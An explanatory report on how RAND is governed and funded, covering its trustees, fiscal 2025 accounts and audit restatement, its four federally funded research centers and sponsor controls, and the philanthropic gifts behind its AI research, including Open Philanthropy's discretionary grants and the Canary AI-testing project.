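# How RAND is funded and governed: trustees, federal research centers and philanthropic money for AI work

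## What is RAND, who governs it and where does its money come from?

RAND is a nonprofit research organization based in Santa Monica, California. Its staff study public policy, from health care and schools to military strategy and artificial intelligence (AI), and the US government pays for most of the work. RAND also runs a graduate school of public policy and has subsidiaries in Europe and Australia. Its AI research has attracted large private gifts. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommended most of the known ones. Since 2023, these gifts have contributed to a public dispute about RAND's independence. How much they matter depends partly on who controls RAND and how large gifts are compared with its other income.

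### From Air Force project to nonprofit

The Army Air Forces started Project RAND in 1946 at the Douglas Aircraft Company, which built military planes. RAND says its name is a contraction of "research and development". According to InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation*, the founders included General H. H. "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, and Donald Douglas, the president of Douglas Aircraft.

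By late 1947, Douglas executives feared that their closeness to RAND might create conflicts of interest on future hardware contracts, according to doc.surf's *RAND Corporation*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. A firm may have a conflict if it helps the Air Force think about which weapons it needs and then bids to build them. In February 1948 the chief of staff of the newly created US Air Force approved a plan to turn the project into an independent nonprofit. RAND incorporated in California on May 14, 1948, and took over the Project RAND contract from Douglas on November 1. It also had philanthropic support from its first year. InfluenceWatch reports that an interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation and a private bank loan together came to $1 million.

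### Who decides what

A board of trustees has final authority over RAND. RAND's *Leadership* page listed 23 trustees in April 2026. The chair is Michael Leiter, a partner at the law firm Skadden, Arps and a former director of the National Counterterrorism Center. RAND says trustees help ensure that the organization pursues its mission, manages its resources wisely and meets its obligations as a nonprofit. They also help with fundraising.

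The board chooses its own members. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for fiscal 2023 (Form 990, which US nonprofits file annually), RAND answered that it had no members or stockholders, that nobody outside the board could appoint a trustee, and that no board decision needed an outsider's approval. RAND's fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30. According to those answers, no federal agency or donor has a right to a seat. RAND (2026) announced the latest election in April: Victoria Coleman, William Downe and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty replaced three trustees who had completed their terms, and the board reelected Leiter. RAND did not state how long a term lasts, though it supplies its governing documents on request. Trustees can evidently serve for a decade, since Chuck Hagel, a trustee in 2026, is also listed in the fiscal 2016 return in ProPublica's *Rand Corporation*,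 an entry in its database of nonprofit filings.

Committees handle much of the detailed oversight. Siviq's *The Rand Corporation*, a third-party copy of the fiscal 2024 tax return, reproduces RAND's description of two of them. The audit and risk committee reviews the audited accounts and the tax return, and hears regularly from the ethics and compliance officer. The compensation and leadership development committee reviews the president's performance every year, compares the salary with market surveys and an outside consultant's advice, and recommends a figure to the full board, which decides. For fiscal 2024, RAND reported paying its president about $1.04 million, plus about $71,000 in other compensation. The largest payment to any trustee that year was $6,100.

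RAND relies heavily on trustees' own judgment to manage conflicts of interest. Each year, trustees give the general counsel a written list of affiliations that might raise a conflict. They also sign a statement that they will recuse themselves from any matter where they believe a conflict may arise. RAND keeps a formal record of recusals.

RAND classed 21 of its 22 voting trustees as independent in fiscal 2024, up from 18 of 24 the year before. On Form 990, independence depends on a trustee's pay from the organization and financial dealings with it, not on past work for its clients. Several trustees have had careers at RAND's clients. Hagel is a former secretary of defense, and Janet Napolitano is a former secretary of homeland security. Both departments sponsor federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) at RAND. An agency pays for an FFRDC, and an outside organization runs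 it under special rules. (The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Coleman and fellow trustee Stefanie Tompkins both directed DARPA, the defense department's advanced research agency, and Gordon-Hagerty ran the National Nuclear Security Administration.

None of these people still holds the government post, so they cannot award RAND a contract. They know RAND's clients well, which should help them recognize weak defense research but may also make them slower to ask whether RAND depends too much on the agencies they used to run. The board also includes people from outside government: the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, the journalist Soledad O'Brien and the chairman of Snap Inc., Michael Lynton.

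Jason Matheny has been RAND's president and chief executive since July 5, 2022, and is also a trustee. A chief research officer, Jim Mitre, and the heads of seven research divisions work under him. Four of the divisions deal with the Air Force, the Army, national security and homeland security. The other three cover health; education, employment and infrastructure; and "global and emerging risks", which includes AI. Matheny proposes raises for officers and research heads, and the compensation committee decides on them.

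RAND also has advisory boards, including ones for national security, social and economic policy, and global and emerging risks. Their members offer advice, contacts and support but have no authority over RAND. Some people who do have that authority also serve on these boards. Downe chairs the social and economic policy board, and Coleman sits on the national security board.

### Contracts, grants and gifts

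RAND's income arrives on different terms, and the terms determine how much say the payer has over the research.

Under a contract, a client pays RAND for research. The contract sets out the work, the timetable and the date of the final report. RAND treats the finished study as the product sold and records the revenue as it does the work.

A grant supports research rather than strictly buying it, but it often comes with conditions. A government grant generally reimburses RAND for allowable costs as it incurs them. A foundation may set performance conditions or limit how RAND can use the money, and may keep the right to take back what RAND has not earned. In that case, RAND counts the money as revenue only once it has met the conditions.

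A gift is money that a donor gives without asking for a specified research product in return, though the donor can restrict it to a subject or a period of years. Some donors make discretionary gifts, which let RAND's president choose the research. RAND lists gifts as "contributions" in its accounts and records an unconditional promise in full in the year the donor makes it, even if the cash takes several years to arrive.

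These categories don't exactly match the two big revenue lines in RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for fiscal 2025. The "contracts and grants" line combines public and private money. It totals $426.2 million, of which $335.0 million came from exchanges, which are mostly contracts, and $91.2 million from other agreements, which are mostly grants. A foundation grant for a particular study is therefore counted in the same line as an Army contract, and the "contributions" line is lower than RAND's total philanthropic income.

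### The fiscal 2025 accounts

RAND's revenue and other support came to $555.7 million in fiscal 2025, up from $510.7 million the year before.

| Source | Fiscal 2025 ($ million) | Share | Fiscal 2024 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and grants | 426.2 | 76.7% | 426.5 | 83.5% |
| Contributions | 96.7 | 17.4% | 32.7 | 6.4% |
| Investment returns | 30.1 | 5.4% | 49.2 | 9.6% |
| Other income | 2.7 | 0.5% | 2.3 | 0.5% |
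| Total | 555.7 | 100% | 510.7 | 100% |

Contributions almost tripled, rising by $64 million, more than the increase in total revenue. Revenue from contracts and grants barely changed, and investment returns fell.

Some of that jump reflects timing, because RAND has to record promised gifts up front. At the end of the year, donors still owed it $49.5 million in unconditional pledges, up from $26.3 million a year earlier. One donor accounted for about two-thirds of the $49.5 million. A steadier measure adds new contributions that RAND could use at once ($24.7 million) to older gifts whose restrictions ended during the year ($44.9 million), for a total of $69.6 million. That is about 13% of all unrestricted revenue and support, up from 7% in fiscal 2024. The share still nearly doubled by this measure, but it grew less than the rise from 6% to 17% suggests.

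Much of the new money is not tied to a particular field. Among the funds that donors restricted by time or purpose, the balance for "general support" rose from $18.4 million to $42.2 million over the year, becoming the largest. The balance for global and emerging risks grew from $8.6 million to $18.6 million.

RAND's expenses rose 17% to $544.4 million, with most of the increase going to research. Because contract and grant revenue was flat, gifts presumably paid for a good part of the increase. The trustees also control $209.8 million of investments that carry no donor restrictions, equal to between four and five months of spending at the 2025 rate. That money would help if one funder left, but it could not replace federal funding for long.

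### How much of the money is federal?

RAND states in its accounts that federal agencies provided 92% of its "United States Contracts and grants revenues" in fiscal 2025, and 89% the year before. These percentages exclude contributions, investment returns and contracts outside the United States, so the federal share of RAND's total revenue is smaller. In fiscal 2025 it was at most 71%, or $392 million, which is 92% of all contracts and grants revenue, including any from outside the country.

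A better estimate of the federal share comes from the schedule of federal awards, a list that organizations with substantial federal funding must submit for audit. In RAND's *Uniform Guidance Supplementary Financial Report* (2026), the schedule totals $323.0 million for fiscal 2025, including about $1 million in student loans. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 398739*, a third-party copy of the government's Federal Audit Clearinghouse record, has the same total. This amount equals 58% of RAND's total revenue, or about 61% if investment returns are excluded because they fluctuate with the markets.

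The 58% is probably a little low. The schedule covers grants and contracts that reimburse costs, so it would leave out a fixed-price federal contract. It also tracks cash, whereas the main accounts record revenue as RAND earns it, so the two never match exactly. A fair estimate is about three-fifths, and at most 71%.

The awards are concentrated in security. The Department of Homeland Security accounted for $56.7 million. One award from the Office of the Secretary of Defense was worth $46.2 million in the year, and one from the Air Force was worth $31.7 million. By comparison, the National Science Foundation's total was $2.8 million. About $21 million of the federal money reached RAND indirectly, through universities, local governments and other intermediaries.

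Federal spending at RAND has risen every year since fiscal 2022. ProcurementExpress' *The Rand Corporation* puts it at $269.8 million in 2022, $299.8 million in 2023 and $315.4 million in 2024. It reached $323.0 million in 2025, but the federal share of total revenue fell that year from about 62% to 58% because gifts grew much faster.

Funding from foreign governments is harder to measure. RAND lists "allied non-U.S. governments, agencies, and ministries" among its research funders but gives no amounts, and its audited accounts have no separate line for them. The revenue of its overseas subsidiaries gives a rough sense of scale. According to Siviq, RAND Europe had revenue of $20.3 million in fiscal 2024 and RAND Australia had $1.8 million. Together that is about 4% of the group's total before adjusting for payments between its parts. That share does not measure foreign-government funding,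 because the subsidiaries may have private and nonprofit clients, and a foreign ministry could also hire RAND's American offices directly.

### The restatement and the audit finding

When RAND published its fiscal 2025 accounts, it had to correct errors in its 2024 accounts that were large enough to matter to a reader. The main errors concerned gifts. Staff had not always moved money from the restricted category to the unrestricted one after a donor's time limit had passed, and they had labeled some gifts as restricted to a purpose when they were not. The correction moved $9.3 million into the unrestricted category as of September 30, 2024, but left RAND's total net assets unchanged at $495.6 million. A separate correction moved $3.4 million of contract and grant revenue from fiscal 2024 to earlier years.

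The auditor, RSM, classed the problem behind the gift errors as a material weakness. This is the most serious grade of fault in an organization's financial controls, and means there is a reasonable possibility that a significant error will get into the accounts and not be caught in time. It does not mean that money went missing or that RAND broke a donor's terms. RSM gave the corrected accounts a clean opinion and found that RAND had complied in all material respects with the rules on its major federal programs. The copy of the clearinghouse record at ProcurementExpress shows zero findings despite the weakness, apparently because it counts only problems with federal awards.

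The cause matters more for RAND's AI funding than the dollar amount does. RSM blamed a manual process for releasing restricted money and concluded that management had not adequately checked donor agreements for conditions, or for whether they gave management "full discretion" over the spending. RAND's bookkeeping was therefore unreliable in distinguishing discretionary gifts from restricted ones. The previous year's audit had found a milder problem with gifts, in which the fundraising staff incorrectly described a reduced pledge to the accountants, who then recorded it incorrectly.

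RAND agreed with the new finding and introduced a checklist so that staff reclassify pledge money once the cash comes in, which should deal with the late releases. RSM had also asked for a written assessment of each gift's conditions and restrictions, reviewed by a supervisor, when RAND records the gift. RAND's published plan does not mention the assessment or the review. The plan is also unclear about dates, giving a completion date of September 30, 2025, in one place and describing corrective actions as "scheduled for FY26" in another.

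## How do the federal research centers work, and what can their sponsors control?

Most of RAND's federal money comes through four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). In fiscal 2025, RAND spent about $236 million on contracts from the four departments and offices that sponsor these centers, or 73% of the total in its schedule of federal awards. The rules for FFRDCs give a sponsor considerable power over what RAND studies and publishes for it, but they also require RAND to remain objective and independent.

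### Why the government uses FFRDCs

An agency that wants outside advice on a new missile may have to share secret war plans and confidential data from rival manufacturers, which an ordinary contractor could use to win other business. The agency's own staff could do the analysis, but they may lack the expertise or have a stake in the program. An FFRDC is an outside organization that gets access most contractors never have and, in return, accepts limits on its other business. Fear of the same kind of conflict of interest led Project RAND to leave Douglas Aircraft.

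Some FFRDCs are large laboratories, and others do systems engineering. RAND's four centers produce only studies and analysis.

### The rules

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchasing, including the use of FFRDCs. For decades its FFRDC rules were in section 35.017. In 2025 the government began rewriting the whole regulation, and a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring matches the old section to new sections 35.401 to 35.409. The main duties are the same in both versions. Agencies can adopt the new text through "deviations" from the regulation, but the changeover is incomplete. The procurement website SamSearch still carried section 35.017 as the official text in April 2026, and in July the law firm PilieroMazza (2026) expected the remaining formal rules to come over the following months.

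The new text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, requires a written sponsoring agreement between the agency and the center. The agreement states the center's purpose, how the parties would close the center and divide its assets, and whether it may work for anyone besides the sponsor. The agreement can last up to five years, and the agency can renew it for up to five more at a time.

The center gets special access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary information, and to federal employees and facilities. In exchange, it must operate in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor and be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other activities or relationships that could bias its advice to the government or give it an unfair advantage over competitors.

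A center may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies or bid against them for federal contracts, except for a contract to run an FFRDC. Another federal agency can hire the center only if the sponsor allows it and the private sector cannot do the work.

These limits apply to the centers, not to all of RAND. The ban on competing exempts the parent organization's other activities, and one provision describes the duty to disclose as covering a center's affairs "as an FFRDC". These rules don't require RAND to ask a sponsor before accepting foundation money for AI research outside the centers, although an individual sponsoring agreement could be stricter. The conflict-of-interest rule would still matter if a donor's money could bias a center's advice.

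The same part of RAND can work both inside and outside a federal research center. According to RAND's *About NSRD*, the National Security Research Division runs one of the defense centers and also works outside it for the State Department, allied defense organizations and philanthropic foundations.

Before extending an agreement, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether it has alternatives and whether RAND manages the center cost-effectively. It must also assess whether the center can remain objective and independent. The head of the agency then approves or ends the sponsorship. The FAR does not provide for an outside judge, so the sponsor assesses the independence of its own adviser, though an agency that wants candid advice has good reason to take the question seriously.

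### RAND's four centers

| Center | Sponsor | Typical subjects | Spending in fiscal 2025 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Research Institute (NDRI) | Office of the Secretary of Defense | International security, intelligence, weapons buying, military personnel | 79.3 |
| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC) | Department of Homeland Security | Disaster preparedness and recovery, acquisition, operations, regulation | 56.7 |
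| Project AIR FORCE | Under Secretary of the Air Force | Air and space power, strategy, technology, logistics | 54.5 |
| Arroyo Center | Army Staff | Doctrine, force design, training, recruiting | 45.5 |

The sponsors and subjects come from RAND's own list. Each spending figure is an estimate made by adding up the contracts under one sponsor, because RAND's schedule of federal awards lists contracts by number rather than by center.

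NDRI has the widest range of users, serving the secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps, the defense agencies and defense intelligence. Project AIR FORCE descends directly from the original 1946 project, and the Arroyo Center dates from 1982.

HSOAC is the newest center. According to Defense Daily's *DHS Sticks With RAND To Lead Homeland Security FFRDC*, the Department of Homeland Security awarded RAND a $494.7 million contract in 2016 to run HSOAC, which replaced the Homeland Security Studies and Analysis Institute. The department later chose RAND again, for up to $495 million over five years. The contract numbers in RAND's schedule suggest that this second term began in fiscal 2022, so it would end around 2027. Split evenly, the ceiling would be $99 million a year, far more than RAND spent under the contract in fiscal 2025, so the ceiling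 on such a contract is a poor guide to RAND's income.

No single sponsor's contracts equal more than about 14% of RAND's total revenue. But contracts for the three military centers together equal almost a third, and all three centers ultimately depend on the Department of Defense. Federal agencies also reimbursed RAND about $2.9 million in fiscal 2025 for staff temporarily assigned to the government, and most of that money came from defense offices.

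### One study, from request to publication

In January 2026 Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, ordered a study from Project AIR FORCE on space-based interceptors, weapons in orbit that would destroy missiles in flight. The contract database HigherGov (2026) lists the order at up to $950,000 for nine months of work, ending on October 14. The stated purpose was to inform the command's decisions about the interceptor program.

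Researchers and officials can discuss what to study, but a project at a federal research center must fit the center's mission and have a government office willing to pay for it. Sponsors therefore make the final decision on most topics, though RAND chooses a modest amount of research itself. Some RAND reports list "independent research and development" provisions in the contracts for its defense centers as their source of funding.

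Space Systems Command placed its order as a sole-source purchase, meaning that it considered only RAND. Federal law allows this when an agency wants to maintain an essential research capability at a nonprofit or an FFRDC. The order fell under the Air Force's existing master contract with RAND, which sets general terms for several years, with each study ordered separately. Air Combat Command placed another order the same way in December 2025, agreeing to pay up to $1 million for a year's work on reducing the risks of replacing Minuteman nuclear missiles with the new Sentinel, according to HigherGov (2025).

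RAND's schedule lists one $31.7 million Air Force order and about 50 other orders, none above $2.5 million. The Air Force apparently also pays a fee on top of RAND's costs, since HigherGov lists a separate $953,000 order from January 2026 titled "Need for Fee 2025".

RAND's researchers then carry out the study, using any classified or proprietary data the sponsor provides. RAND sends the draft to peer reviewers, and Air Force specialists also review many Project AIR FORCE drafts, according to the published reports. The sponsor's experts can catch errors that an outsider would miss, but they can also press for gentler wording, and a reader of the final report cannot tell which happened.

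Releasing research is a separate decision, and the FFRDC rules do not settle who makes it. The FAR encourages agencies to share research results but leaves security and data protection to each agency's own regulations. The Department of Defense's regulations give the government a great deal of control. Officials decide what is classified, and the responsible office chooses a distribution label for each unclassified technical report, which can range from public release to circulation only within the department. Defense contracts also commonly forbid contractors to release unclassified information about their work without the contracting officer's approval, with exceptions such as fundamental research. Published NDRI reports often include a note that both the sponsor and the department's prepublication office reviewed them for security.

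Officials may not lawfully classify information merely to avoid embarrassment, but this protection does little to prevent publication delays or restrictive labels on unclassified reports. An unpublished study leaves few public traces apart from a contract entry like the one for the interceptor project.

### What replaced the $417 million contract

NDRI works under the same kind of master contract. The last one took effect in January 2021, had a ceiling of $417 million, and covered policy research for the secretary's office, the Joint Chiefs, the Navy and the combatant commands. The government negotiated it with RAND alone and committed no money at signing. GovCon Wire, a trade publication, reported at the time that the department expected the work to finish by December 31, 2025.

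The department kept issuing large orders late in the contract's life. In June 2025 its research and engineering office placed a two-year order worth up to $32.4 million, titled "Research and Development Services", according to HigherGov (2025). RAND had spent only $2.4 million by the end of September. The public entry for an Air Force study usually shows its subject, but the entry for an order this broad shows almost nothing about what the department asked RAND to do.

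No new master contract was in place by the end of December 2025, and the government extended the old one to June 30, 2026. The replacement came on July 2. ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* reproduces the official notice, which gives a value of $452.5 million, or $985.6 million if the government uses every option to extend or expand the work. Again, the department committed no money at the award. Jamison's *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order* (2026) describes the award as a single order under a larger contract. But the official notice uses the term "task order contract", and the award's number has the format of a master contract, so it is almost certainly the successor to the 2021 agreement.

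The notice gives an estimated completion date of August 1, 2026, only a month after the award. That is probably a mistake, because $452.5 million is more than five times what RAND spent on contracts from the secretary's office in all of fiscal 2025. If the initial period is five years, like the last contract, the new ceiling averages about $90 million a year, up from $83 million. That is an increase of roughly 9%, which is less than inflation since 2021. The government could make the contract much larger by exercising its options, but it doesn't have to.

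### AI studies for federal sponsors

RAND's centers were studying AI for the government well before the recent surge in private gifts. In 2019 NDRI published an assessment of how ready the Department of Defense was to use AI. Congress had required the study, and the department's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center sponsored it. RAND's researchers found serious weaknesses in every area they examined and concluded that the Joint Center lacked the visibility and authority to do its job.

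In January 2024 Project AIR FORCE published a five-volume study of the limits of AI in warfare, covering uses such as cybersecurity, maintenance and mission planning. One concern was that a model trained on peacetime data might fail in a war. Later that year HSOAC published an assessment of global catastrophic risks that Congress had required the Department of Homeland Security to produce. It covered six threats, including AI, nuclear war and severe pandemics.

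The 2019 study is good evidence that a center can publicly criticize the office paying for it. But Congress had asked for that assessment, and an office that commissions a study on its own initiative has more freedom to withhold an unwelcome result.

RAND lists the national security implications of emerging technology among the priorities of the division that runs NDRI, and says the division's agenda follows the department's. The schedule of federal awards does not sort contracts by subject, so it is unclear how much the sponsors spend on AI.

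### The Pentagon Papers and the limits of sponsor power

The most famous breach between RAND and its sponsors concerned the leak of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US decisions on Vietnam that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara commissioned in 1967. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, worked on the history and later had access to a copy at RAND. He began photocopying it in 1969 with help from Anthony Russo, a former RAND colleague, and the *New York Times* started publishing excerpts in June 1971.

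Defense Secretary Melvin Laird responded by tightening the government's control of access, ordering the Air Force to take custody of the classified documents that RAND held. RAND's president, Henry Rowen, resigned in the aftermath. But the Air Force did not close its center, and Project AIR FORCE is still at RAND more than 50 years later.

The episode shows how quickly a sponsor can restrict access to secret material, and how badly that could hurt an organization whose research depends on it. It is weaker evidence of what happens when RAND reaches an unpopular conclusion, because what the government objected to was Ellsberg's leak. In October 1969 he and five RAND colleagues had publicly called for US withdrawal from Vietnam, and RAND's management did not stop them. Public opposition to the war was evidently much less dangerous for RAND than losing control of classified documents.

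Ending a sponsorship is more drastic. An agency that wants a new center must publish its plans at least 90 days ahead and show that existing sources cannot meet the need. A military department must also report to Congress and wait 60 days before spending defense money on it. In the meantime, the agency would lose researchers who know its programs and already hold security clearances. These obstacles discourage a sponsor from dropping RAND in a moment of anger, but they would not stop one determined to change course, as the operator of Homeland Security's previous center found in 2016.

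Control over topics is probably the more important power, because a sponsor can use it every year without confrontation. It can decline to fund a question whose answer might be awkward, and nobody outside will know the question came up. The FAR's duty of independence covers how RAND answers a question but doesn't entitle RAND to funding for it. RAND's self-chosen research and private gifts are valuable partly because they let it study questions that sponsors won't fund, although donors may have preferences too.

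### Budget pressure and lobbying in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration canceled many federal contracts in 2025 to cut costs. RAND's overall federal spending still grew slightly in fiscal 2025, so growth elsewhere outweighed any cuts to the centers that year. RAND's accounts for that year end in September 2025, so they don't cover later changes. Congress has also long used its annual spending laws to cap the staff time that the Department of Defense can buy from FFRDCs.

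RAND worked to show that its centers were worth the money. In 2025 it published a document on savings from its security research, which the political news service Legis1 read as an appeal to a skeptical administration. In it, RAND said that HSOAC had reviewed claims worth over $50 billion and had proposed cutting $4 billion or more from them. These are RAND's own figures, and the government may not have made all the proposed cuts.

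RAND also hired a lobbying firm, Mercury Public Affairs. This was unusual for RAND, which had relied mostly on its own staff since 2002 and had often lobbied on defense bills and FFRDC funding, according to an earlier Legis1 report. The new registration covered only homeland security, and the lobbyists included Bryan Lanza, a former senior adviser to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. The disclosures listed no specific bill, but the hire makes sense because RAND's Homeland Security contract may be up for renewal around 2027.

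Accounts differ on how much RAND paid Mercury Public Affairs. Legis1 reported a total of roughly $538,000, but the quarterly amounts in the same article add up to only $400,000, including $130,000 for the last quarter of 2025. On April 24, 2026, Mercury amended its Senate report for that quarter to show no lobbying activity and no income (Mercury Public Affairs, 2026). If the other quarterly figures are right, the total falls to $270,000. The article also dates the registration to November 2025, whereas the Senate record shows that the arrangement took effect on June 26, 2025. Mercury's work for RAND ended on May 1, 2026, and Legis1 found no sign that RAND had hired another firm to continue it.

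## Who pays for RAND's AI work, and on what terms?

Private donors pay for much of the AI research that RAND does outside its federal centers. The largest known source is Open Philanthropy, which made seven AI gifts totaling $42 million between April 2023 and September 2025. It let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend six of them, worth $32 million.

### Open Philanthropy's gifts

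| Date | Amount ($ million) | Who allocates it | Stated uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 5.5 | Matheny | Technology policy training program, research fund |
| October 2023 | 10.5 | Matheny | Training program, graduate school, China research center, research fund |
| April 2024 | 2.5 | Matheny | Training program, research fund |
| July 2024 | 5.0 | Matheny | "Multiple initiatives" |
| August 2024 | 6.0 | Matheny | Technology and Security Policy Center |
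| May 2025 | 2.5 | Matheny | Training program, graduate school, China research center, research fund |
| September 2025 | 10.0 | RAND, within one project | Canary, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities (over three years) |
| Total | 42.0 | | |

The amounts and uses come mostly from the funder's announcements, such as Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The July 2024 gift appears in Open Philanthropy's grants database, and Open Philanthropy confirmed its date when it announced the August gift. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, pays many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Some of the other dates come from three pages on the Good Ventures website, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy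 Center* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The source for the September 2025 gift is Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of the funder's database entry.

All seven gifts were made before the grantmaker changed its name to Coefficient Giving. The new name appears in RAND's *How We're Funded*, a list of funders for fiscal 2025, where RAND thanks the National Philanthropic Trust for unrestricted money "as recommended by Coefficient Giving". The trust manages donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. RAND doesn't give amounts for individual donors, so this could be the May 2025 gift or one that isn't in the table.

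### Why the tax filings show more

Good Ventures reported nine payments to RAND in 2023 and 2024, totaling $39.3 million, according to *The Rand Corporation*, a profile Grantable compiled from tax filings. The AI gifts in the table for those years total only $29.5 million.

A separate gift for biosecurity probably explains the difference. Open Philanthropy recommended $14 million for RAND's work on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, also to be spent at Matheny's discretion. It brings the total to $43.5 million, which is more than Good Ventures reported.

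Four of the nine payments exactly match the table's AI gifts of April 2023, October 2023, April 2024 and July 2024. The other five total $15.8 million. The largest of these, $10 million in 2023, doesn't match any published AI gift, so it was most likely part of the biosecurity money. No single payment matches the $6 million gift of August 2024, which Good Ventures may have paid in installments. The filings don't show what each payment was for, because the foundation labeled all nine "general support".

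### How a discretionary gift works

Matheny allocates each discretionary gift to one or more of RAND's programs. Open Philanthropy said it made the first gift largely because it had confidence in him, citing his earlier work at IARPA (the US intelligence agencies' research funder), at a technology policy center and in the White House.

Although the gifts are discretionary, Open Philanthropy classifies all six in the table as work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", including the ones that helped pay for a China center and a graduate school. It is unclear from the announcements whether Matheny discussed his plans with Open Philanthropy before it gave the money. The announcements are also a poor record of what each gift paid for. The one from May 2025 repeats the October 2023 list of four uses word for word and still calls the China center "new".

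| | Contract | Restricted gift | Discretionary gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | The client, in an agreement with RAND | The donor sets the subject, and RAND usually chooses the studies | RAND's president |
| Can the payer withdraw? | Yes, but it normally pays for work already done | Only if the gift has conditions that RAND has not met | Not if the gift is unconditional |
| What does the payer get back? | A finished study, and often detailed cost records | Whatever reports the gift agreement requires | Possibly informal updates; the announcements mention no required report |

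Whether a donor can withdraw money depends on the conditions attached to it, not on how narrow its purpose is. At the end of fiscal 2025, RAND had yet to meet the conditions on $20.4 million promised by foundations and other nongovernmental funders, up from $11.7 million a year earlier. Most of the $20.4 million was for specific research.

A donor who has given up control of one gift can still decline to make the next. Matheny received six discretionary AI gifts in just over two years, and anyone who needs new money that often has a reason to keep the donor satisfied. But he doesn't need the donor's approval for each study, as he would with a series of project grants.

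The same funder once helped pay for a single RAND report. In 2014 Vermont was considering legalizing marijuana, and a state law required a study of the consequences by January 15, 2015. The law specified some of the topics but provided no money. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*, RAND's lead researcher estimated that a useful study would cost at least $123,000. The state contributed $20,000, and Good Ventures gave the remaining $103,000.

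Good Ventures and its partners published a long explanation of that grant. In it, they described RAND's rates as "fairly high" and worried that the report might not be much better than a cheaper researcher's. They also talked to the lead researcher after the report came out. The October 2023 gift was about 100 times as large, and its public explanation is only a few sentences long. Open Philanthropy may have examined that gift just as carefully in private, but outsiders have much less to check.

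### What the money built

Matheny used the first gift to start the technology policy training program and a fund for studies of emerging technology and security that RAND thinks policymakers need. Both received money from at least three of the later gifts.

The China center is now the RAND China Research Center, directed by Jude Blanchette. It is part of the global and emerging risks division, which also has a forecasting program and a center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work). The graduate school offers master's degrees in technology policy analysis and national security policy, though Open Philanthropy did not specify what its gifts to the school paid for.

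The Technology and Security Policy Center, which received the whole $6 million gift of August 2024, no longer operates under that name. RAND's new Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), directed by Sella Nevo, builds on that center's work and on the work of the Meselson Center, which studied biological threats. Because CAST covers both fields, the funder's distinction between AI and biosecurity gifts no longer matches how RAND organizes the research.

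RAND lists eight research areas for CAST. The center studies how to protect advanced AI models from theft, how much computing power and electricity the models need, and whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. It also works on detecting new pathogens and on "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural biological molecules, which might endanger people, animals and plants. CAST is also developing AI analysts to do some of its research. In September 2026 it published a paper on US strategy for artificial superintelligence, according to RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*.

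### Canary and the Audacious Project

The second large source of AI money is the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organization TED. In October 2024 it announced support for Canary, a collaboration between RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The award was about $38 million, of which METR expected about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The remaining $21 million or so was presumably for RAND.

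METR tests whether AI systems can act autonomously in dangerous ways, while RAND focuses on misuse, especially in biology. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) says the goal is that, by 2027, any new AI system can undergo rigorous safety tests before its release.

The Audacious Project's donors include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott, the Skoll Foundation and the Valhalla Foundation, though METR did not say which of them paid for Canary. At least some of the money for Canary came directly from individual foundations. Grantable lists a 2024 payment of $333,334 from the High Tide Foundation to RAND for "the project Canary".

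Adding Open Philanthropy's $10 million gift of September 2025 to the $38 million could count some money twice. Open Philanthropy describes Canary's work in nearly the same words as the Audacious Project does, so the two funders may have been supporting the same plan and budget.

RAND also puts its own flexible money into related research. RAND's *Canary* lists both the Audacious Project and "RAND's discretionary research funds" as funding sources. Those discretionary funds could include Open Philanthropy's gifts, but RAND doesn't break them down.

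### Other donors and what RAND discloses

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of AI safety research, gave about $1 million to the Technology and Security Policy Center in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* traces the gift to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps him and other donors choose grants. The $1.022 million total includes $22,000 in matching money. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, paid RAND $1 million in 2024, and the Waking Up Foundation paid $250,000. Both funders support the global and emerging risks division, but their tax filings describe the payments too broadly to show whether the money was for AI.

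RAND thanks 19 philanthropic supporters of the division, without giving amounts. They include Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Longview, the German group Effektiv Spenden and the Pew Charitable Trusts. The division's advisory board is also on the list, so at least some of its members seem to help fund the division. The division studies climate change and biological threats as well as AI, so some of these donors may have no interest in AI.

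RAND's funding statements vary in detail. The one for Canary names its main donor. The one for CAST says that donors support much of the center's research and that the center chooses much of it independently, but it names no donors and refers readers to the RAND-wide donor list. That list shows who gave RAND at least $100,000 in the year, but not which donor paid for which AI study. Even RAND might find it hard to trace a discretionary gift to a particular study, because money from several donors can go into the same research fund.

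### Does RAND take money from AI companies?

At least one company with a large AI business pays RAND. Microsoft's Dutch arm is on RAND's fiscal 2025 list of private-sector clients whose active projects totaled at least $100,000. RAND does not say what the work was about, so it may not have concerned AI.

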